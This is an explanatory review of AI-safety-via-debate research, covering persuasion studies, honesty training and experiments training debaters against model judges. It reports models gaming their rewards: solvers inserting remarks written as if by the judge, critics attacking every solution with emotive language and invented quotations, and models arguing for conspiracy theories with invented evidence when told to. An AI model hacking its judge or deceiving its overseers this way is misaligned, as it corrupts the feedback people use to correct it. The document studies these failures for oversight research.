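The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, and the others from all three experiments together.

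The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to use, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's average.

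Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

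Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. Before coaching, the human debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The most likely reason is the volume of information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants'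 sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and Claude by 21.3%. When the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, they found no remaining effect on donations from either. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

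The result with the constrained AI may be the most useful one for debate, because debate protocols usually limit how much each side can write. An AI debater under such limits would lose most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Human debaters are therefore better stand-ins for AI debaters under a tight limit than in an open-ended chat, at least if they are as good as the coached champions.

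An AI system keeps its breadth of knowledge even under a length limit. The coached debaters spent about 16 paid hours preparing for ten issues, while a model can argue about other issues without any preparation. This breadth would help both sides of a debate, and it is hard to predict which would gain more. The honest debater is more likely to recognise that an obscure claim is false, and the dishonest one is more likely to know obscure facts that are true but misleading.

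### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments resemble consultancy more than debate because nobody argued against the persuader. They also had no answer key, so the researchers could measure how far people's opinions moved but not whether those opinions became more accurate. In a debate, two persuaders push the judge in opposite directions, so the effects of greater skill may cancel out. Greater skill improves the judge's answers only if it helps the true side more than the false one.

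The quiz in Liu and colleagues' experiment had an answer key, and the persuaders argued for the false answer about half the time, as consultants do. Quiz takers got 70.2% of answers right on their own. Averaged over true and false assignments, they also got 70.2% right with a human persuader, and 68.8% with Claude. The 1.4-point drop with Claude could be chance, but we would expect a drop if stronger persuaders make consultancy worse. If AI advisers make consultancy less accurate and debate stays as accurate with AI debaters, human-only experiments understate debate's advantage over consultancy.

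A judge who can't recognise false claims might still reject them once an opponent points them out. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give some idea of how well this works. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had a model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued for the theory. The model then rebutted the false claims from that conversation, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started.

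This is encouraging for debate, but the researchers had helped the rebuttal by telling participants that the first conversation had misled them. An honest debater can accuse an opponent of lying, but the opponent will deny it and the judge has to decide whom to believe.

### Honesty training

So far, AI debaters look harder to judge than human ones. However, developers' efforts to make their models honest make judging easier, because a model that is reluctant to lie is a weak dishonest debater. This may be why GPT-4 was bad at lying in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

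Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied whether models argue better for what they believe. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated each model's answers as its beliefs. The models then debated each other, each arguing both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy.

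However, when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, compare each debater's arguments for and against what that debater believed, it tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds.

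The judge's beliefs could explain why the debaters won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 rated lower. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal. If the judge usually agreed with the debaters, as models trained on similar text might, the debaters would win more often when defending their beliefs even if they argued just as persuasively for answers they thought were false.

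Training models to win debates could remove this advantage, depending on what causes it. A model may argue less forcefully for a claim it believes is false because its developers trained it to be honest. Debate training rewards every successful false argument, so that effect would probably fade. But true answers may also have better evidence behind them, and that advantage, which debate relies on, could last. Carro and colleagues' questions had no correct answers, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations, and they leave open whether the pattern will persist in highly capable AI.

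Models' reluctance to argue against their own views seems shallow. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely gave up their own view when they had no description of the judge.

Costello and colleagues also found that an instruction was often enough to make a model argue for something false. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations and was about as effective as the version without safeguards. In a later experiment, they gave four newer models permission to invent evidence:

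| Model | Share of conversations in which it promoted the theory when told to | Change in belief when told to argue for it | Change in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | Belief fell |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it. The other three models followed their instructions, and the true side had no consistent advantage. Whether a model will argue for a false claim therefore depends on how its developer trained it, so experiments may get different results just because they use different models.

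Costello and colleagues also restored the reluctance by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while it remained about as good at arguing against them. Part of the fall came from conversations in which it stopped promoting the theory. The remaining effect did not depend on obvious falsehoods, since the model could choose true but misleading facts. Dishonest debaters in the OpenAI physics experiments had also done this, so a rule against false statements would not be enough to make a debater honest.

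Human-only experiments make both debate and consultancy look worse than experiments with models that are reluctant to lie, because people who have agreed to lie will at least try. Neither comparison would hold for a model that had learned to lie whenever lying wins.

### Two copies of one model

Human debaters differ in skill, and the better one sometimes wins with the worse answer. AI debaters can be two copies of the same model, which removes this problem.

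The rating system that Carro and colleagues used, which resembles the one in chess, gives an idea of how much it matters. A debater who is rated $d$ points above the opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Suppose defending the true answer is worth 200 points, so that the honest side wins 76% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled. Now suppose one debater is 200 points better than the other, about the gap Carro and colleagues found between OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The honest side wins 91% of the time if it has the better debater, because its lead is then 400 points, but only half the time if it has the weaker one, because the two advantages cancel. With sides assigned at random, the honest side wins about 70% of the time on average.

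The value of 200 points for the truth is invented, but uneven pairs bring judge accuracy closer to 50% as long as the truth is any advantage at all. Human-only experiments therefore make debate look slightly worse than debates between equals would.

Two equally skilled debaters can still produce bad answers. Irving and Askell expected debaters to produce worse answers when they can't think of the important arguments, and hoped only that misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy if the two sides were "reasonably well matched". Two copies of the same model are perfectly matched, but they also overlook the same things. If one has learned a false fact, so has its opponent, whereas a person who has misunderstood something may face an opponent who knows better.

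This changes what honesty training does. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer can argue for it as well as an opponent can argue for the truth. If models are also more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, then on questions the model gets wrong, the dishonest debater has the advantage. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's belief is correct, and $w$ the probability that the judge chooses the answer the model believes. If $w$ is the same whether or not the belief is correct, judge accuracy is

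$$pw + (1-p)(1-w).$$

With $w = 0.8$, accuracy is 74% if the model is right on 90% of questions, but only 56% if it is right on 60% of them. In a debate between copies, the judge would then mostly learn what the model already believed.

This problem doesn't show up in human-only experiments because researchers choose questions the debaters can answer. Developers would want to use debate on harder questions, where $p$ is lower by an unknown amount.

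Shared blind spots could also help a debater that knows its answer is false. A person has to guess what an opponent will miss, but a model can check whether it could find the flaw in an argument itself, and its opponent would probably do no better. That would make it easier to choose an obfuscated argument that the honest copy can't refute.

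## What happens when debaters are trained to beat the judge?

Training makes a debater better at winning the judge's vote, but not necessarily more truthful. A trained debater may use arguments that an untrained one would rarely use, so a judge who does well with ordinary debaters may do badly with trained ones. When researchers trained language models to convince a judge without an opponent, the models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training against an opponent reduced this in an experiment at Google DeepMind, though the opponent also learned to exploit the judge. The judges in all these training experiments were models, so the results don't show how well people would judge trained debaters.

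### Ordinary debaters and winning ones

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell asked of each human-only experiment whether "the winning debate strategy" is honest. The word "winning" matters, since honest debaters picked at random might win only because their opponents had never practised lying to that judge. AI debaters won't be a random sample, because once a developer has chosen a judge, training produces debaters that suit that judge, either by being helpful or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

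The same caution applies to capable AI debaters that have not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers, concern how judges cope with typical arguments (average-case robustness), not with the most misleading arguments a debater could produce (worst-case robustness).

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that each false argument has a 5% chance of fooling the judge. A dishonest debater comes up with $n$ independent false arguments and uses whichever works best. The debater fails only if none of them works, so the chance of success is

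$$1-0.95^n.$$

If a judge sees through 95% of misleading arguments and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one argument fools it is 5% for a single argument, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. The chance rises even though the judge is no worse at judging each argument.

If an opponent exposes four in five of the arguments that would otherwise have fooled the judge, only 1% of false arguments still work, and a dishonest debater's chance of success with fifty arguments falls to about 39%. But searching through 250 arguments brings it back to 92%. An opponent who always exposes the same share of misleading arguments therefore makes the search longer but doesn't stop it. To keep the debater's success rate down as the search grows, the opponent has to expose a larger share.

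| Number of false arguments to choose from | No opponent | Opponent exposes four in five | No opponent, judge fallible on only half the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 50% |
| 250 | Over 99% | 92% | 50% |

These figures depend on the debater being able to tell which arguments will fool the judge. The debater learns this from the judge's verdicts during training, but would have to predict it in a single debate.

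They also assume that the arguments succeed or fail independently, but real arguments about the same question tend to resemble each other. If the fifty arguments are ten ideas in five wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the chance of success is 40% instead of 92%. Some questions may also be harder to judge than others. In the last column of the table, false arguments fool the judge 10% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest. The average is still 5%, but the debater can't win more than half the debates, however many arguments it searches through.

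Correlated errors therefore protect the judge on any one question, but they can make the judge easier to exploit across many questions. If a confident tone sways the judge on every topic, a debater that discovers this once can use it in every later debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes systematic errors, the mistakes that judges make predictably, from noise, the random variation in people's answers, because asking more often averages out only the noise. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting systematic errors instead of by being right.

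### Choosing the best of many arguments

Researchers can test this kind of selection without training a model. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) used 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Weaker models, acting as judges, scored the results. These scores let the researchers estimate how accurate the answers would be if the solver always submitted the highest-scoring of up to 20 solutions.

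Claude wrote some correct solutions, unlike the dishonest debater in the calculation, so selecting among its solutions could raise or lower accuracy. On the visual puzzles, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, the same method lowered accuracy, even though the chosen solutions convinced the judge more often.

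Adding a critique prevented this fall in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. The researchers detected no advantage in using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one, but with so few questions, they could easily have missed a small advantage.

Selection handles each question separately, so it can't find a trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment gives this as a reason real training might lead to more judge hacking than selection does.

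### Training without an opponent

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. They first trained the debater to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The debater then wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers continued the debate from both. They scored each version by the judge's confidence at the end, and trained the debater to write speeches more like the higher-scoring one.

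They also trained a version of the model as a consultant, with nobody opposing it. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The consultant also seems to have learned what convinces one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4o, judge the consultants and debaters from several stages of training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

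The judge hacking was much more obvious when Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in school mathematics competitions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The trained model's reward was the share of votes in its favour, regardless of whether its answer was correct.

The solver's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to include remarks written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also declared some problems flawed and used authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer with no answer key would have seen only the rising reward and couldn't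 have known when to stop training.

When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge also carried over to new problems better than the mathematical skill of a model trained on the correct answers. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, the judge's errors would be systematic, and a debater would need to discover each one only once.

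Other researchers have had similar results in mathematics. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that model judges without special training for the task are easy to exploit. At Google DeepMind, every solver that trained alone against a model judge learned to hack it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

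### Adding an opponent

In the debate version of the DeepMind experiment, the judge voted after a critic had argued that the solution was wrong. The same model played both solver and critic, under different instructions. If the solver received a share $r$ of the votes, the critic's reward was $1-r$.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed roughly level. Training directly on the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed

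$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the truth. A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the absence of a later decline. They pooled four training runs with a critic and three without, and had only one run that used the correct answers. Their statistical comparison also counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes it too confident.

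Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, and least reliable when there was no critic. When the solver could reply, it was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

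The critic had to train alongside the solver for this to work. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critique is as good as a carefully chosen one, possibly because picking the best of 20 solutions is a short search, while over a long training run a solver can find arguments that a fixed critic never exposes, as with the 250 arguments in the calculation above.

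In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training against an opponent raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. It also raised judge accuracy on 433 questions by four percentage points. The debater learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant learned to quote less.

The debaters' replies to each other don't seem to have caused the improvement. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the arguments, and averaged accuracy over the stages of training:

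| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from having arguments for both answers. Debates with one speech each, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as debates with two speeches each. This is encouraging for cases where the judge only needs to see the best quotations from each side, but it only weakly supports the original case for debate, which relies on the honest debater being able to refute lies.

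### Critics that hack the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained one model, the open Qwen3-30B, to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of their two protocols, the solver could answer the critique, and the critic then gave the final reply.

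The solver became more accurate in every run. With the small judge, debate worked better than training without a critic but worse than training on the correct answers. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods performed about the same, probably because this judge could already recognise nearly all correct solutions at the start.

But in the longer protocol, the small judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language and to save its attack for the end, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge gave too much weight to emphatic criticism, and the rules gave the critic no reason to be honest. With the stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

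The solver could keep improving while the judge got worse because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. A correct solution could still receive a higher reward than an incorrect one even if the judge rejected both most of the time.

Wells and colleagues call the results "signs-of-life". The training curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate instructions than on those for the comparison without a critic. They propose penalising critics for objections that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or just lead to subtler kinds of judge hacking.

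Kenton and colleagues ran into the same problem. In their early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. They got good results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then the critic quibbled over the wording of problems, and with the weakened judge it made up quotations and errors. The word limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking is probably the default in debate training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

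After training, critics behaved the same way whether or not they had been told to be honest. One set of instructions described the critic as an honest broker whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. The reward could also favour correct answers. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it started out far less accurate but learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problems won more votes. Experiments that instruct debaters without training them may therefore reveal little about how the same models would behave after training.

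A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers, and it learned to make this distinction. When they instead rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

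Rewards based on theory may not prevent these problems either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover–estimator debate, a protocol that theorists designed to counter obfuscated arguments. The rewards closely followed the theory's assumptions, but the results made Guan and Hou doubt that such protocols are reliable when debaters learn by trial and error.

How much a dishonest critic matters depends on what developers want from debate. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the solver's first answer once training is over, so they accept a critic that lies as long as the solver's answers get better. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not. Human-only experiments instead measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the judge's verdicts got worse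 while the answers got better. A protocol could therefore fail a human-only test and still be useful for training, and one that passes might not improve the answers in training.

### From model judges to human judges

None of these experiments trained debaters against human judges, and some of the tricks depend on weaknesses that human judges may not share. For instance, a person would probably notice if a solution contained remarks written to look like the judge's own. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, and that people overseeing superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways.

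People also make systematic errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit one of four known biases, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. This shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the correct and incorrect sides equally often, so the shift did not depend on being right. The experiment was too small to show which biases mattered.

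The nine-point effect came from debaters that nobody had trained. The researchers based the manipulations on a list of known biases and kept a debate if at least one of six model judges moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Training against human verdicts could explore a much wider range of manipulations and combine those that worked, so the effect could be larger.

Developers would probably use a model as the judge during training even if they wanted human judgement. Kenton and colleagues note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too many for people to judge quickly. They expect people to design the rules and audit the results instead. If the judge is a model that imitates human verdicts, like the one Arnesen and colleagues used, debaters could exploit both the human errors it has copied and any errors of its own.

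### The case for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, which narrow a dispute round by round as the OpenAI physics debates did. Carro and colleagues describe the argument's crucial test as worst-case robustness across the claims that debaters can reach.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. A trick that works on one juror may not work on the others, so a debater has to find an argument that fools most of them at once. Suppose there are three jurors, each false argument has a 5% chance of fooling any one of them, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that it fools at least two is

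$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.7\%.$$

A debater with fifty arguments to choose from now succeeds about 30% of the time, compared with 92% against a single judge.

This depends on the jurors making different mistakes. If 1% of false arguments exploit a weakness that all jurors share, the debater with fifty arguments succeeds at least 39% of the time, however large the jury is. Several copies of one model would therefore make a poor jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata likewise predict that majority votes will preserve shared biases. They leave open how diverse a jury needs to be, whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight to give to their confidence, and whether to mix people with models. Early tests of juries have had mixed results.

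Irving and Askell had already noted that majority votes can make bad judgement worse as well as good judgement better. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which is about independent voters. If an argument has a 40% chance of fooling each juror, it has only about a 25% chance of fooling a majority of eleven. If it has a 60% chance of fooling each juror, the chance of fooling a majority rises to about 75%. A larger jury would protect against most false arguments but do worse than a single judge against any argument that fools most people, and training rewards debaters for finding those arguments.

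## Which findings about human judgement should survive new training algorithms?

Findings about how people respond to a particular kind of argument should outlast changes in how developers train AI. Averages such as judge accuracy are less likely to last, because they also depend on which arguments the debaters choose. One of the most durable findings is probably that people prefer arguments for what they already believe. Judges' strategies are less stable, since people adjust them based on the debaters they meet and their opinion of AI.

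### The argument from unchanging people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected training methods to change, possibly so much that debate would become obsolete. They thought experiments with people would still be useful, because whatever replaced debate would also have to learn from human judgements. They wrote that "the algorithms may change; humans will not," but claimed only that knowledge from the experiments would partly transfer.

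To see which part transfers, suppose that dishonest debaters use several kinds of argument. Judge accuracy is then

$$A=\sum_k s_k r_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the share of debates in which the dishonest debater uses arguments of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is how often the judge gets those debates right. If people don't change, $r_k$ may stay the same, but $s_k$ is up to the debaters.

For example, suppose a judge is right in 95% of debates where the dishonest debater makes plain factual claims, and in 40% where the dishonest debater uses technical jargon. If human debaters use jargon in one debate out of ten, the judge's accuracy is 89.5%. If AI debaters learn in training to use it in seven out of ten, accuracy falls to 56.5%, even though the judge is the same. To know that this could happen, an experimenter would need to have recorded accuracy separately for each kind of argument, not only the average.

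Even the separate figures don't cover arguments that no human debater thought of, and they depend partly on the opponent. A more skilled honest debater might explain the jargon and raise the 40%.

### What should carry over best

Findings about judges' weaknesses should carry over better than findings about their strengths. Experimenters can establish a weakness with one argument that reliably fools people, but to establish a strength they would have to know how judges respond to every argument a debater might try.

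Changing the rules of a debate can remove a weakness in how people judge it. Some judges stopped debates too early, so Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round after the first one and whenever they change which side they favour. Developers can train judges, change the format, or give up on questions that people judge badly. Irving and Askell saw this freedom to intervene as an advantage over most social science, which tries to describe people as they are.

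Rankings of protocols should transfer better than absolute accuracies. If real questions are harder than those in the experiment, or real judges are more tired, accuracy will probably fall under every protocol, but the best protocol may stay the same. The ranking can change if something affects one protocol more than another. For example, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

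A ranking could even reverse with the same people in every role. Judges in that experiment were right 60% of the time with dishonest consultants and 74% of the time overall. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those. If a share $q$ of consultants were honest, accuracy would be

$$0.88q+0.60(1-q).$$

This exceeds the 84% that judges achieved with debate when $q$ is above about 86%. The real threshold would probably be lower, because judges would trust consultants more if they knew that most were honest.

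Outside experiments, an AI adviser would normally argue for the answer it considers right, which researchers call open consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with a leading model as an open consultant. Debate's advantage over an adviser who lies half the time may therefore not hold against one who is usually right.

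Irving and Askell thought that negative results might be easier to believe than positive ones, because they expected AI to become harder to supervise as it improved. But some failures have causes that researchers can fix. Debate failed in Parrish and colleagues' experiments with stories, but Michael and colleagues' better result suggests that this failure didn't apply to debate in general.

### Prior beliefs

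The influence of judges' existing beliefs should be as stable as any fact about them. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as "abortion should be legal in the US", and then had them rate the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave strong evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or relied on things like authority and popularity.

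In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), people rated good arguments higher, but an argument's agreement with their own beliefs affected their ratings more. In the first experiment, the effect of agreement was about three times as large as that of argument quality. The results were similar when people rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

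A third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. In an example from *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), the premises are, in order, that abortion protects women's health, that it treats human lives as disposable, and that it protects women's control over their own bodies. The conclusion is that abortion should be legal. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants still preferred the version that matched their own politics.

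Deans-Browne and colleagues repeated the main result with 152 Americans. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. These experiments share an author, but Stanovich and West had already reported in 1997 that people's beliefs predicted their ratings of short arguments better than the arguments' quality did. The tendency has lasted for almost three decades, which supports the idea that people don't change much.

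The threefold difference is less likely to be stable. It would shrink if the good arguments were much better or the bad ones much worse, and it would probably grow if people cared more about the topics. Favouring arguments for one's own beliefs can also be reasonable, because someone with good reasons for a belief has good reasons to doubt an argument against it. The participants rated single arguments about disputed claims, whereas a debate judge hears both sides.

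Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied the role of prior beliefs using questions with known answers. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks.

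Debate led to more accurate answers than consultancy, but confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% switched to the right one after a debate if their initial confidence was low, 50% if moderate and 33% if high. Prior beliefs therefore seem to still influence judges when the debaters are AIs.

However, it was often weaker than the pull of a single adviser:

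| Judge's initial answer | Answer the consultant argued for | Judges who ended with the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 90% |
| True | False | 49% |
| False | True | 75% |
| False | False | 19% |

When a consultant argued for the false answer, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer changed their minds. The direction of this effect should carry over to new debaters, but its size will depend on who is arguing and on the question, since most people probably have weaker opinions about how well cloth masks filter than about abortion.

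### Confidence

Judges are too confident when they feel almost certain. Michael and colleagues found this in debates and consultancies, with both human and GPT-4 debaters, when judges said they were at least 90% sure. At lower levels of confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. They did clearly better after debates than after consultancies, but only slightly better than if they had always said 50%. After consultancies, they did worse than if they had always said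 50%.

The finding that people are too sure at high confidence has therefore held up with different debaters and in different subjects. How overconfident they are depends on the debaters as well as the judges. A judge who says "95%" is predicting that the answer is right 19 times out of 20 when arguments seem this convincing. Whether that is true depends on how often the debaters can make a false answer seem equally convincing.

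When judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were at least 95% confident, about 88 of every 100 verdicts were for the honest debater and 12 for the dishonest one. Suppose that training lets dishonest debaters make judges this confident three times as often, while honest debaters do so as often as before. Judges would then give 36 wrong verdicts for every 88 right ones, making them right only 71% of the time. They would feel just as sure as before, so a rule that accepts only very confident verdicts would offer much less protection than the experiment suggests.

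### Answering or deferring

A judge's strategy can also stay the same while its results change completely. Recchia and colleagues found a probable example when they reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People in that experiment chatted with a language model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions, and did better than people without the model or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

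Cross-examining a model may not have helped people on a test of factual knowledge run by Recchia and colleagues. In 399 conversations, people took an average of 4.5 turns to reach a right answer and 5.6 to reach a wrong one. They were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Long conversations did not go with wrong answers for questions about long stories, which fits this explanation, because people had only five minutes and couldn't have known the answers in advance. But people may also have talked for longer when a question was hard, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if talking to the model helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deferring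 to the model probably contributed to the good results.

Deferring can produce impressive figures. If a judge knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, and the model is right on a share $m$ of the others, the judge's accuracy is

$$k+(1-k)m.$$

A judge who knows the answers to half the questions and defers to a model that is right on 90% of the rest scores 95%. If the model is right on 90% of all the questions, the judge outscores it without assessing any of its arguments.

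Now suppose the model is right on only 20% of the questions that the judge can't answer, because those questions are harder or because the model has learned to mislead. The same judge, using the same strategy, scores 60%. With two options per question, tossing a coin whenever they didn't know the answer would give the judge 75%.

People will use more capable models for questions that few judges can answer, and judges can score well on these questions just by deferring to the model. A judge who knows only 5% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 90% of the rest scores 90.5%, almost all of it from the model's own accuracy. A test of a protocol therefore needs to show that judges do better than they would by deferring.

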